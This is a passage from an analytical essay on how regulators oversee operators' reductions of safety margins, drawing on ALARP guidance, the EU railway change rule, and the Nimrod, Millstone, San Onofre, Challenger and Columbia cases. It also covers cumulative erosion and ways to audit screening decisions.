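At the lower figure, the second room costs 50 times what it is worth, which is grossly disproportionate by any of Locke's factors. At the higher figure, it costs half what it is worth, and the operator clearly has to keep it. The calculation can't settle the matter, so the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the operator has to show gross disproportion, it can't do so without ruling out the higher figure.

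The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator that Locke once led, allows duty-holders to relax their controls when circumstances change, provided that risks remain as low as reasonably practicable. In guidance for its staff, HSE measures costs and benefits from the present situation. The operator has already paid to install an existing protection and can count only the cost of keeping it, so removing it is harder to justify than refusing to add a new one. A saving is also not a sufficient reason to remove a protection. HSE says the law prevents it from accepting a "less protected but significantly cheaper option" where the safer one would not be grossly expensive.

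HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, an older instruction to inspectors of hazardous installations, said more bluntly that relaxing a control would be "exceptional". Its examples were new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than previously thought, and a significant fall in the number of people at risk. HSE has since withdrawn the instruction, but the examples are still helpful. In both, the danger has decreased, which is not the case when an operator merely wants the space.

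Operators sometimes use a subtler argument to avoid repairing a protection that has broken down. If a gas detector fails two years before an offshore platform is due to close, repairing it provides only a tenth of the safety benefit that it would have provided with 20 years to go, so the cost may look grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The industry calls this argument "reverse ALARP", and its own trade association, Oil & Gas UK, rejects it. *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014), which the association published, says that the operator must still repair the detector, because installing it means that having it is good practice, unless the original reason for the protection has gone, for example because there is no longer any gas.

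That reasoning is somewhat incomplete, because an operator may have installed a detector out of unusual caution, when few others in the industry had one. If installing it creates a permanent duty to keep it, cautious operators have a reason to install less. ONR is more willing to accept a short remaining life as a reason not to add a protection to an old plant than as a reason to remove one. It may agree that an improvement is not worthwhile if the plant's closing date is irrevocably fixed, typically within ten years. Two otherwise identical plants could therefore both comply with the law, even though one must keep a protection that the other never had.

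### Six questions for a railway

The European Union's railway rule bases the amount of review a change needs on more than the consequences of failure. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), in its 2015 version, covers technical and operational changes, and organisational changes that could affect operations or maintenance. Unless national rules define what counts as significant, the company first assesses whether its change affects safety. If it does, the company uses six criteria to decide, "by expert judgement", whether the change is significant.

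A significant change must go through a formal risk management process, and an independent assessor checks both the process and the results. If the company decides a change is not significant, it only has to keep a record justifying that decision.

Consider a railway where, after any work on a signal, a technician who took no part in it checks the wiring. The company wants the technician who did the work to check it alone, using a list on a tablet. The check would clearly be less independent, but nobody can say how many more faults would get through.

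| Criterion | The wiring check |
|---|---|
| How bad could a failure be? | Very bad. A wrongly wired signal could show green with a train ahead, and two trains could collide unless some protection outside the signalling stopped them. |
| Is the change new to the industry or the company? | Partly. This company has never relied on technicians to check their own wiring. |
| Is it complex? | No. One person does the work of two. |
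| Would the company be unable to monitor it? | Largely. The company used to learn about wiring mistakes from the second technician. |
| Would it be hard to reverse? | Not at first, but it would become harder as the second technicians left or lost practice. |
| What other recent changes did the company judge not significant? | Last year it shortened the technicians' training and moved the work to night shifts. |

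On these answers the change looks significant, mostly because of the first, fourth and last rows. The company can reach that conclusion without estimating how many faults the second technician catches. But the regulation doesn't weight the criteria, so a manager who wanted to avoid the independent assessor could stress that the change is simple and easy to undo.

The questions about monitoring and reversal are especially useful for an unquantified margin, because a company that can detect a loss and undo it has less need to predict it. They can also lead to a better proposal. If the company kept the second check for one signal in ten, chosen at random, it would find out how many mistakes technicians miss in their own work. After a year or two, it might be able to quantify the margin.

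The last criterion addresses the worry that small reductions add up, because it requires the company to review recent changes that seemed too small to matter. The regulation does not define "recent".

The company makes all these judgements itself, and outsiders might never see a change that it has classed as not significant. The company also usually appoints the independent assessor, who may even be someone inside the company if they meet the regulation's criteria for competence and independence.

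### Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto an exposed hot pipe (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, led the independent review of the loss and published it in October 2009.

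The defence company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up the Nimrod's safety case, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser, according to extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. It ended in March 2005, 18 months before the fire. Haddon-Cave found that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and had missed the key dangers. He called the safety case the best opportunity to prevent the accident.

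He blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people who wrote the safety case already believed its conclusion, so writing it had become a "tickbox" exercise, in the words of the summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

Thirty good years were weaker evidence than they seemed. If a fault of this kind destroyed one aircraft in the fleet every 60 years on average, the fleet would still have about a 61 per cent chance of going 30 years without such a loss.

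Nimrod is a hard case for the fifth view because the view's main elements were in place. The authors had to write a justification, they had an independent adviser, and it was obvious that a fuel fire might destroy an aircraft. Sorting by consequence would have put the fuel system in the highest category, but it would not have made anyone read the argument more sceptically.

Unlike a proposed change, the Nimrod was already in service. When an operator fails to justify moving its pumps, they stay in separate rooms and the plant keeps running. For the Nimrod, admitting that the case had failed might have meant grounding aircraft that the air force was using. The burden of proof protects people only if someone is prepared to act when the operator does not meet it. Refusing a new change causes fairly little disruption, so the fifth view is stronger for new changes than for a danger that has been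 in the design for decades.

### The reforms and the replies

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but change how people write them. *The folly of 'paper safety'*, an article by the safety consultancy Risktec, lists his six principles: a safety case should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". "Home-grown" presumably means that the people who run a system should write its case, since they know most about it and have to live with the result. He also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", which might prompt engineers to start by looking for dangers rather than reassurance.

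The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, 18 of them only in principle, according to *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014) by the Military Aviation Authority (MAA). It rejected the other four, including the new name and a professional body for safety experts. The MAA itself is one result of the recommendations, and began work as a regulator of military flying in April 2010.

Risktec defended the method by pointing out that safety cases were fairly new to the armed forces and that industries with longer experience had struggled with similar problems. It concluded that safety cases are worthless unless safety is part of the engineering and the daily operations. This is probably true, but it means a regulator cannot count on a safety case to restrain an operator that doesn't already take safety seriously.

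A better defence is that writing the case forces people to think about things they would otherwise miss. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, describing safety cases as "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves". But a regulator cannot easily check how hard people thought, only whether the document exists and is complete. Spending is not a reliable sign of thought either, because a larger fee can simply buy a longer document. Consultancy fees for a second Nimrod safety case came to more than £3 million, according to Human Factors 101.

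### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

One bad safety case does not show that the method fails in general. Inquiries examine accidents that safety cases failed to prevent, so they miss the accidents that safety cases did prevent, such as a fire avoided because an engineer noticed a hot pipe while writing the safety case.

Comparing accident records would be fairer, but major accidents are too rare for that to work well. If 100 plants without safety cases each had a one in 1,000 chance of a major accident every year, they would have two accidents on average over 20 years. If safety cases halved the risk, 100 similar plants that used them would have one on average. But the plants without safety cases would have one accident or none about 41 per cent of the time by luck alone, so the comparison could easily fail to show the benefit.

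Governments also tend to change several things at once after a disaster. *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) noted with approval that when the Ministry of Defence adopted a new approach to safety cases, it also created an independent airworthiness authority, reorganised who was personally responsible for safety and set up a new system of accident inquiries. If military flying later became safer, it would be hard to say how much the safety cases had contributed.

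A more practical test would examine the reviewers. A regulator could plant serious errors in a set of safety cases, send them to independent assessors and count how many errors the assessors found. It could also record how often a review led an operator to change or abandon a proposal. Neither figure would directly measure how many accidents safety cases prevent, but a regulator could collect both within a few years. If reviewers missed most of the planted errors, or their reviews never led an operator to change or abandon a proposal, there would be little reason to trust the reviews on which this view depends.

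## Do operators recognise and report reductions correctly?

Under all five views, the operator's staff are the first to judge a change, and they can go wrong in three ways. Two competent engineers can disagree about the same change. An engineer can make an honest mistake, such as screening out a change that nearly everyone would agree needed a full evaluation. Or someone can suspect that a margin has shrunk and put off reporting it.

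These failures need different remedies. Clearer rules would reduce disagreement, and training or a second check would catch some mistakes, but neither would do much to stop an operator from stalling. It is often hard to tell from the records which failure occurred.

### When reviewers disagree

The direct way to measure disagreement is to have several qualified people assess the same changes without seeing one another's answers. Some US Department of Energy contractors do something similar when they recheck their own decisions. EFCOG's *Best Practices in Process Monitoring Reviews and Assessments*, a collection of these checks, includes a 2013 procedure from a contractor in Nevada. Every quarter, a team there rechecks at least 5 per cent of the completed full evaluations and 10 per cent of the screenings, and team members are not supposed to review their own work.

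However, the reviewers see the original answer and the reasons for it before deciding. They use a checklist to judge whether an independent reviewer "can reach the same conclusion as the preparer". That standard is easier to meet than requiring the reviewer to reach the same conclusion alone, since people often accept plausible arguments they would not have thought of themselves. The team leader records any disagreement between members in the report, so the contractor may have useful data on disagreement, but EFCOG gives no figures.

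A simple agreement rate could also be misleading, because most changes are trivial. Suppose two engineers each screen the same 1,000 changes and each send 20 to a full evaluation. If only ten changes are on both lists, the engineers still agree about 980 of the 1,000, or 98 per cent. But they agree about only a third of the 30 changes that at least one of them sent to a full evaluation. A useful study would have to report both figures.

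There are indirect signs that disagreement was common. In *Best Practices in Support of Implementing the revised DOE USQ Guide*, Mitchell (2011), who led the contractors' working group on unreviewed safety questions, reported that the way contractors dealt with possible flaws in their safety analyses had varied between sites, between facilities and sometimes within one facility over time. He blamed thin guidance and confusing terms. He was not describing how contractors screened changes, but he also listed screening and the margin of safety among several long-running disputes that a committee of department officials had helped to resolve.

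People can also agree and still be wrong. Under one site's written instructions, engineers had to determine whether a change could reduce the margin of safety "as described in" the safety basis. The department's rule at the time had no such restriction. Two engineers who followed the instructions could have agreed every time and both missed margins that the safety basis didn't describe.

### Mistakes in screening

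The most specific published finding on mistakes comes from a contractor's self-assessment, which found 65 written procedures at a single facility that staff did not recognise as subject to the process. Anyone could have changed those procedures without screening the change. The usual explanation was that a higher-level document already set the safety controls for the work, but some of the 65 had no such document. The assessors concluded that the contractor had not shown it could identify all the procedures it needed to screen.

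This was a serious gap, but EFCOG does not report that any change to the 65 procedures had reduced a margin. The contractor and the department later agreed on which kinds of document the process should cover. The department's reviewers then judged the site's process adequate overall, but noted that it still lacked an approved procedure for keeping its document lists up to date.

Contractors' self-assessments often set a pass mark instead of publishing an error rate. In several of EFCOG's examples, a facility passes if 90 per cent of the changes in a sample of screenings did not need a full evaluation. A facility that screened out 200 changes a year could therefore get 20 of them wrong and still pass. The standard for full evaluations is stricter, and a facility fails if even one change that needed the department's approval didn't get it. But only the 90 per cent standard applies to a change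 that was wrongly screened out.

Small samples also miss rare mistakes. Suppose a facility screens out 200 changes in a year, four of them wrongly, and a team rechecks 20 chosen at random. The chance that the team's sample contains none of the four is:

(180 × 179 × 178 × 177) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 65 per cent

In most years, the team would find no mistakes. The Nevada contractor sensibly tries to improve the chance of catching some by concentrating on physical changes and technical procedures. But this means the share of mistakes in the sample would not be a fair estimate of the share among all its changes.

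The DNFSB wrote in 2018 that it was "not confident" contractors were consistently carrying out the process well. The department was then proposing to stop approving the yearly updates to each facility's safety analysis. In 2001, the department had said these approvals should take "minimal effort" if contractors followed the process properly, because it would already have approved the important changes. By 2018 it was complaining of considerable difficulty and repeated rounds of review. The board suggested that poor screening might be one reason, although a new mission or a major redesign would also require a long review. It thought the department should find out the cause before dropping the approvals.

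### Millstone

During past refuellings, the operator of Millstone Unit 1 in Connecticut moved all of the reactor's fuel into a storage pool. Used fuel keeps giving off heat, so the pool needs enough cooling for everything in it. But the plant's safety analysis treated moving only part of the fuel as the normal case.

George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, petitioned the NRC with a citizens' group. They alleged that the company had knowingly violated its licence for about 20 years and had used false statements to obtain earlier amendments (NRC, 1996). They also asked the agency to refuse the amendment the company was then seeking for its refuelling practice.

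The NRC (1995) granted the amendment that November, explaining that its approval depended on the company adopting design changes, revised procedures and stronger administrative controls that the plant had not had before. The approval therefore did not show that the earlier refuellings had been acceptable.

The NRC told the company that its staff either had failed to recognise that they were departing from the safety analysis or had recognised it and not told the agency. The staff had a good opportunity to notice when the company applied to store more fuel in the pool. Its engineers analysed whether the cooling could cope with various transfers of fuel, but nobody who prepared or reviewed the application asked whether those transfers matched what the plant actually did.

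The regulator missed the problem too. The NRC's inspector general found that the inspectors stationed at the plant were unfamiliar with parts of the safety analysis that dealt with refuelling, and had not realised that moving the whole core was inconsistent with that analysis.

In *Lessons Learned from Millstone Unit 1*, the NRC's chairman, Jackson (1995), asked her staff to re-examine the rules that let operators make changes without prior approval. She made the request on 30 November, three weeks after the NRC announced the amendment, and wanted to know how the agency could have recognised the problem earlier. The agency rewrote the rules in 1999.

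Millstone shows a weakness in any rule that applies only when someone proposes a change. The crews were repeating an established practice, so nobody had an obvious reason to propose anything. Rechecking a sample of old screening forms would find such a problem only if someone had filled in a form. Comparing the safety analysis with what the crews did would have been more useful.

### San Onofre

Southern California Edison, the operator of San Onofre in California, did put its change through the process. It replaced the steam generators of two reactors without asking the NRC to approve the new design as a whole. In a steam generator, hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils separate water outside them. The tubes contain the radioactive reactor water, so they are part of one of the barriers that the 1999 rule protects.

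One of the new steam generators at San Onofre leaked in 2012, about a year after the company installed it. Inspections found premature wear in the steam generators of both reactors. The NRC blamed vibration caused by design changes, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*. The company permanently closed the plant in 2013.

Members of Congress and campaign groups questioned the company's use of the rule. The resulting inquiry, NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014), examined how well the agency had overseen that use. World Nuclear News reported that the inspector general concluded the NRC had missed an opportunity to notice the design changes during a 2009 inspection. According to Utility Dive, a former NRC official told the inquiry that the agency might have discovered the flaw if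 it had required a licence amendment. The NRC and the company said that the rule allows replacements of similar design as well as identical ones.

The former official and the company could both be right. The rule requires an evaluator to predict what a change will do. If the engineers sincerely believed that the new tubes would not vibrate badly, they could have answered "no" to every question about the risks of vibration and still followed the rule correctly, even though their prediction was wrong. The failure of the tubes therefore does not prove that someone misapplied the rule. It also does not prove that the NRC would have found the flaw, since its reviewers might have accepted the same prediction.

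San Onofre better supports a different point, that a rule based on predicted effects can't catch a reduction nobody predicts. Sorting changes by how much harm a mistake could do, as the fifth view recommends, would at least have made independent engineers more likely to check the prediction.

Inspectors may differ as much as operators do. A personal blog, *NRC OIG's San Onofre Inspection Quotes* (2014), reproduces passages attributed to the inspector general's report. In one, the inspection team's leader recalled that each NRC region interpreted the inspection procedures differently. She also said that there was no specific training on the rule for plant changes. This is one person's second-hand recollection, but it suggests that a regulator should test its own inspectors before relying on them to measure operators' mistakes.

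The NRC accepted that it needed to improve. Its staff were already reviewing their response to San Onofre, and they added to that review three issues the inspector general had raised about oversight of the rule. The agency then announced 17 actions, some intended to give better assurance that plants were complying with the rule (NRC, 2015).

According to the NRC, a petitioner also alleged that the company already knew about defects in the design when it evaluated the change. The agency separately investigated whether the company had wilfully failed to give it complete and accurate information, and later closed the investigation (NRC, *Closure of Investigation*, 2014). Neither the allegation nor the investigation is evidence that the company hid anything, and the wear in the tubes would look the same whether or not it did.

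### Waiting to declare a problem

A contractor that discovers a possible flaw in its safety analysis has a reason to delay declaring it, because after the declaration it may have to restrict work until it has evaluated the situation. Work can often continue while the contractor is still "looking into" the matter.

Some investigation is reasonable, because a surprising measurement may come from a faulty instrument. The Department of Energy's guide therefore allowed a short period, "hours or days but not weeks", to confirm that an analysis might be inadequate. If the problem was clear from the start, the contractor was supposed to declare it immediately.

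The DNFSB found that contractors did not always make these declarations in time, which delayed the measures needed to make facilities safe. In some cases they had waited because they did not consider the information "mature" enough. The board wanted the department to turn the time limit into a requirement. It also thought that contractors should call information immature only in exceptional cases, and that the department should define maturity if it was going to accept this as a reason for delay. The board did not say how many declarations were late or by how much.

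Contractors measure timeliness, but the result depends on when they start counting. One measure in EFCOG's collection counts a notification as late if it comes more than seven days after the facility's manager becomes aware of the issue. Suppose an engineer notices a problem on 1 March, discusses it with colleagues and tells the manager on 20 March. If the contractor notifies the department on 26 March, the notification counts as on time, although 25 days have passed since the engineer noticed the problem. The engineers may have needed that time, or they may have waited because they knew that telling the manager would start the seven-day count.

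Financial pressure can encourage operators to delay finding or reporting problems. Mitchell noted that the department's headquarters had traditionally warned its site offices not to discourage contractors from declaring problems. A declaration was not supposed to count as poor performance, although failing to use the process properly could. But he added that the officials who wrote performance incentives into contracts might not know this. If a contractor loses part of its fee whenever it reports a possible flaw, it will probably report fewer of them. At Davis-Besse, commercial pressure also helped postpone work that could have exposed the problem sooner.

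The number of declarations is a poor guide to how well an operator is doing. A site that reports 20 possible flaws in a year may have worse analyses than a site that reports two, or it may have staff who are more willing to speak up.

### How to find out

The best test would be a blind re-review of changes that operators screened out. Researchers would take a random sample of a year's screened-out changes from several operators and remove the original answers and reasons. They would mix in some changes that had gone to the regulator, so that reviewers could not assume the answer was always "no". Two qualified reviewers from other organisations would judge each change independently.

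Comparing the two reviewers with each other would measure disagreement, and a panel that included the regulator would measure mistakes by settling the cases in which either reviewer differed from the operator. If the reviewers often disagreed about the same change, the rule would probably need clearer wording, and a mismatch with the operator would be weak evidence of the operator's incompetence. The operator's screening would be the more likely problem if the reviewers nearly always agreed with each other but not with the operator.

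The sample wouldn't have to be enormous. If 1 per cent of screened-out changes were wrong, the chance of finding no mistakes in a random sample of 300 would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5 per cent

Finding no mistakes would therefore be fairly strong evidence that the rate was below 1 per cent, assuming that the reviewers could recognise a mistake. Operators that together screen out 5,000 changes a year could still be getting nearly 50 wrong. That might be tolerable if the changes affected light fittings, but not if they affected emergency pumps, so the researchers would also need to report what each wrongly screened-out change affected.

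A blind re-review would still miss changes that nobody logged. To find those, one team could walk through a plant and compare its equipment and working practices with the safety analysis, while another looked for changes in purchase records and work orders. The overlap between their findings would give a rough idea of how many both had missed. Suppose the first team finds 30 unlogged changes, the second finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. If the teams' chances of finding a change are independent, the estimated total is:

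(30 × 20) / 12 = 50

Together the teams have found 38 different changes, so about 12 would remain undiscovered. The true number would probably be higher, because a change that one team finds easily is likely to be easy for the other too.

To check for delay, investigators could take a set of declared problems and search emails, maintenance records and test results for the date when someone first had reason for concern. They could then see whether the gap between that date and the declaration was longer when declaring the problem would have stopped profitable work. They should also look for concerns that people raised but the operator never declared, since a study of declarations alone would leave out the longest delays.

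## Do small approved reductions add up to a large one?

A regulator can judge each change sensibly and still end up with a plant it would never have approved as a whole. The Department of Energy gave this as a reason for refusing its contractors any numerical tolerance. In its 2010 guide, it warned that a contractor could make many changes over the years, each within the tolerance, that together produced a "massive increase in operational risk". The department would not have consciously accepted that increase, and nobody would have recorded it in the safety basis.

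How fast the risk grows depends on how the tolerance is defined. Suppose each change may raise the yearly chance of an accident by up to 10 per cent of its current level, with no limit on the total increase. After ten changes the chance can reach 2.6 times the original (1.1¹⁰), and after 50 it can reach 117 times.

The allowance for radiation doses in the 1999 reactor rule, a tenth of the remaining distance to the legal limit, shrinks each time an operator uses it. If every change takes the full allowance, the share of the margin left after n changes is 0.9ⁿ. For a calculated dose that starts at 25 rem, against a limit of 300, this gives:

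| Changes | Calculated dose (rem) | Share of the original margin left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 100% |
| 1 | 52.5 | 90% |
| 5 | 138 | 59% |
| 10 | 204 | 35% |
| 20 | 267 | 12% |

Ten changes that each count as minimal have made the dose eight times as high. The dose never reaches the limit, and the tenth change can add only about 11 rem, compared with 27.5 for the first.

### What the reactor rule does about it

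The Nuclear Regulatory Commission set other caps that would often stop these increases much sooner. Under the 75 rem guideline for a fuel-handling accident, an operator that starts at 25 rem could go to 52.5 with its first change but could add only 22.5 with its second, and any real increase after that would need approval. The guideline for a burst steam generator tube is generally 30 rem, so an operator at 25 could add only 5. However, for a version of that accident in which the cooling water already contains a surge of radioactive iodine, the guideline is the full legal limit, so a dose of 204 rem is possible in principle.

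Other parts of the rule also limit accumulation. An operator needs approval if a change would move an accident into a more frequent class, break an engineering code or exceed a barrier limit. These limits are firmest where they can be checked against a number. An operator can make a change that increases the likelihood of a malfunction without approval if the increase is "minimal", and no figure shows how many minimal increases it has already made.

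The commission saw this problem when it drafted the rule. It proposed that operators describe, in each periodic update of the safety analysis, how every change had affected the probability and consequences of accidents and any related margins. This would have let its staff track the combined effect of the changes. Many commenters objected that they would have to put numbers on increases they had judged only in words. The commission dropped the proposal, concluding that its specific criteria and the existing duty to update the analysis made the extra burden unnecessary.

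But each update also moves the baseline for judging the next change, which can work against operators too. Suppose an operator improves its filters and cuts a calculated dose from 60 rem to 25. Going back to 60 would later require approval, even though the commission had once accepted that dose, because the increase of 35 rem is more than the 27.5 allowed.

### When there is no number to add up

When a safety margin cannot be quantified, nobody can calculate how much of it is left, and each reduction can make the next one easier to approve. Suppose an operator moves two emergency pumps into one room, then connects them to one power supply, and later has one technician service both on the same day. Sharing a power supply would have looked serious when the pumps were in separate rooms, but it looks like a smaller loss once a single fire can already stop both.

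The effects of reductions in different layers of protection can also multiply. If a railway shortens its technicians' training, they might make twice as many wiring mistakes. If it then weakens the check on their work, twice the share of mistakes might get through. Each decision alone would double the number of faulty signals, but together they would quadruple it. An evaluator who looks at one decision at a time will miss the fourfold increase.

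Both examples are hypothetical. The best-documented real cases come from the American space shuttle, although they differ from these in an important way.

### Challenger

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters. Two rubber O-rings, each just over a quarter of an inch thick, sealed the joint. The designers had not intended hot gas to reach either of them.

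Engineers first found an eroded sealing ring after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. The *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) describes what happened next. NASA recognised in 1982 that the second ring might not seal if the first one failed. It reclassified the joint as having no backup, then waived its own requirement for one. In 1984 it settled on a higher air pressure for the leak test it used to gain confidence in the seal. Air at that pressure could blow holes in the putty that kept hot gas away from the rings, so the test probably made the seal less safe. Only one of the first nine flights had shown damage to these joints, but more than half of the later ones did.

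After a shuttle flight in April 1985 on which gas got past the first O-ring and eroded the second, NASA imposed a launch constraint, which barred further flights until the problem was resolved. Officials then waived it for six consecutive flights. The Rogers Commission also criticised NASA's system for tracking faults because it carried forward only faults outside the experience of earlier flights, so erosion to a depth already seen no longer stood out.

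Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, criticized the reasoning behind these decisions in an appendix, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986). On one flight, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In tests, a ring had failed only when it was cut one full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge has no safety factor even though it still stands, because its designers did not expect the beam to crack at all.

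His objection fits the definition of a margin as the distance to the worst condition known to be safe, which for the O-rings was no erosion. The officials instead measured the distance to failure, and they could not reliably predict how deep the erosion would be on the next flight. Their ratio of two measurements did not quantify the margin.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records and argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the engineers and managers mostly followed the rules. Each time they found unexpected damage, they acknowledged it as a possible danger, analysed it, and concluded that the risk was acceptable. That conclusion became the starting point for judging the next flight. She called this the normalisation of deviance. She argued that the warnings look obvious now because we know the outcome, but at the time they were often mixed or weak.

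The Rogers commission put more of the blame on managers, who overruled engineers' objections to launching in the cold. If Vaughan is right, requiring people to compare each flight with the original design would have helped. But if managers knew the risk and accepted it because of the schedule, a better record would have helped less than giving someone else the power to stop the launch.

### Columbia

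On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven people on board. A piece of insulating foam had fallen from the fuel tank during the launch and damaged the left wing. The original design requirements did not allow the tank to shed foam, but according to the *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003), it had done so on more than 80 per cent of the 79 missions for which there were pictures.

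The board found that NASA had gradually come to treat foam as a maintenance problem rather than a danger to the flight, because ground crews could repair the damage afterwards. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank hit one of the boosters. NASA asked for a study of the cause but flew twice more before it was complete, and the second flight was Columbia's last. When the board's investigators later fired a piece of foam at a wing panel, it made a hole roughly 16 inches across.

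The board identified six earlier flights on which foam had come off that part of the tank, two of which nobody had noticed at the time. All six shuttles landed safely. But even if each such loss had a one in seven chance of destroying the shuttle, six in a row would end safely about 40 per cent of the time:

(6/7)⁶ ≈ 40 per cent

The Department of Energy's warning was about many different changes, each of which makes a facility slightly less safe. Neither accident closely matches it. Foam strikes on other shuttles did not weaken Columbia's wing, and most of what changed between 1981 and 2003 was how NASA interpreted the strikes. Challenger is a closer match because of the waived backup and the higher test pressure. But both cases are mainly evidence that people lower their standard when nothing bad happens, which makes it easier for real reductions to accumulate.

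### Reasons to doubt the argument

Investigators of a disaster usually find warnings that people had come to accept, but they might find just as many in an organisation that never had a disaster. The Columbia board reported that NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 shuttle components whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. Very few of them had anything to do with the loss of Challenger or Columbia. Someone who knew only about Challenger's O-rings would greatly overestimate how dangerous a typical waiver was.

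Leaving out the uneventful cases can also hide a danger, as it did on the night before Challenger's launch. Managers and engineers discussed whether cold made the O-rings more likely to fail, but they looked only at the flights that had suffered damage. Some of those had been cold and some warm, so there was no clear pattern. The Rogers commission later included the flights without damage and found that all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or less had shown damage, compared with only three of the 20 at 66°F or more.

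Some margins are larger than they need to be. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission used to require operators to analyse certain accidents as if the reactor were running at 102 per cent of its licensed power, to allow for errors in measuring power. Some operators then installed better flow meters. If a meter reduces the error to half a per cent, most of the 2 per cent allowance is unnecessary. The commission changed its rule in 2000 so that these operators could use a smaller allowance and run at slightly higher power. Recording each of these changes in a log as an erosion of safety would be misleading.

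A few studies examine more than just cases that ended in accidents. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley ran experiments, including one in which people steered a simulated Mars rover. People who learned that earlier missions had come through similar conditions by luck took more risk than people who did not know this. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley examined American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines became safer after accidents and plainly dangerous near misses, but not after near misses with no clear sign of danger.

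These results support Vaughan's account of how standards slip, since researchers chose the people and airlines for reasons other than a disaster. They do not show how often approved reductions add up to something dangerous. To find out, researchers would have to track the reductions at a whole group of plants for years and check whether plants with more reductions had more equipment failures, which are common enough to count.

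### Keeping track of the total

The simplest remedy is a fixed baseline. An operator would compare each change with the plant that the regulator originally approved, as well as with the current plant. In the dose example, all the changes together could add only 27.5 rem without approval, so the total would stop at 52.5 rem rather than 204. A fixed baseline also works without numbers, because anyone can see that the plant originally had two pump rooms and two power supplies and now has one of each. However, an old design can be a poor standard. After 30 years of new equipment and better knowledge, some differences will be improvements, and someone has to decide when to reset the baseline.

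A running log would record every reduction under the protection it weakens. If the operator files the pumps' move under "buildings" and the shared power supply under "electrical", people may miss the connection. Under "independence of emergency cooling", the two would appear one after the other. The operator and regulator could agree that, say, the third entry under any heading goes to the regulator, however small it is. Answering the European railway rule's question about earlier changes well requires something like this log. The yearly summaries that the Department of Energy receives would not be enough, since they can omit screened-out changes. Even a running log would miss reductions that nobody recognised.

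Expiry dates suit temporary exceptions. If a waiver lapses after a year, someone has to argue for it again rather than forget it. The Columbia board found that more than 36 per cent of those 3,233 waivers had gone ten years without a NASA review. But Challenger's launch constraint shows that repeated approval can become routine. Renewal would be a better check if it required new evidence or a more senior signature each time. Expiry dates are less useful for permanent changes, since few operators would rebuild a second pump room because an approval had expired.

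Deliberately splitting a large modification into many minor ones to avoid review needs a different response from unplanned accumulation. The Department of Energy warned contractors that such splitting could count as an intentional failure to follow its rule in good faith. That warning may deter a contractor who plans the whole series in advance, but it has no effect on one who makes 20 unrelated changes for good reasons.

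A periodic review of the whole plant can catch reductions that the other remedies miss, including those that nobody logged. But it is expensive, and reviewers with so much to cover may not examine any part closely. The Department of Energy and its safety board have argued for years about whether one such review is worth the effort.

### The dispute over annual updates

In 2018 the department proposed to keep requiring contractors to update their safety analyses every year but to stop approving the updates. It argued that contractors were in effect submitting the same changes for approval twice.

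In its *List of Comments*, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board replied that changes a contractor approves for itself could together take a facility outside what the Department of Energy had accepted. It also replied that even when the department has approved each change separately, the yearly update lets it consider their combined effect. The department's own standard for reviewing safety documents told its staff to do this. The board said that if yearly approval was too much work, the department should consider approving updates less often instead of ending approval. It gave no example of a facility where changes had added up in this way.

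The department proposed to review an analysis if it had reason to believe that part of the safety basis had "substantially changed". The board called this criterion vague. It is also poorly suited to catching accumulated changes, because a long series of small ones may never give anyone a reason to review the analysis.

In February 2020 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board issued *Recommendation 2020-1, 10 CFR 830, Nuclear Safety Requirements* (2020). In the covering letter, the board agreed that the rule needed updating but said that the proposal would "actually erode the regulatory framework". That June, the Department of Energy (2020) rejected the parts of the recommendation about approvals because it was still working on the rule.

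The final rule, issued in October, ended the yearly approvals. The Department of Energy said it wanted to base the timing of reviews on risk rather than on "rote annual reviews of changes that have already been approved". That reason fairly answers the complaint about double work, but it does not apply to the changes that contractors had approved themselves and the department had never reviewed. The department promised only to examine whether more guidance on cumulative changes would be useful.

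The board revised its recommendation in June 2021, asking that "timely periodic" reviews of safety bases be required. This time the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, accepted it. The Department of Energy (2021) agreed to revise its review standard as necessary and to have an independent review of how contractors and officials prepare and approve safety documents. It did not concede that ending the approvals had created a safety problem, and it would not commit to changing the rule.

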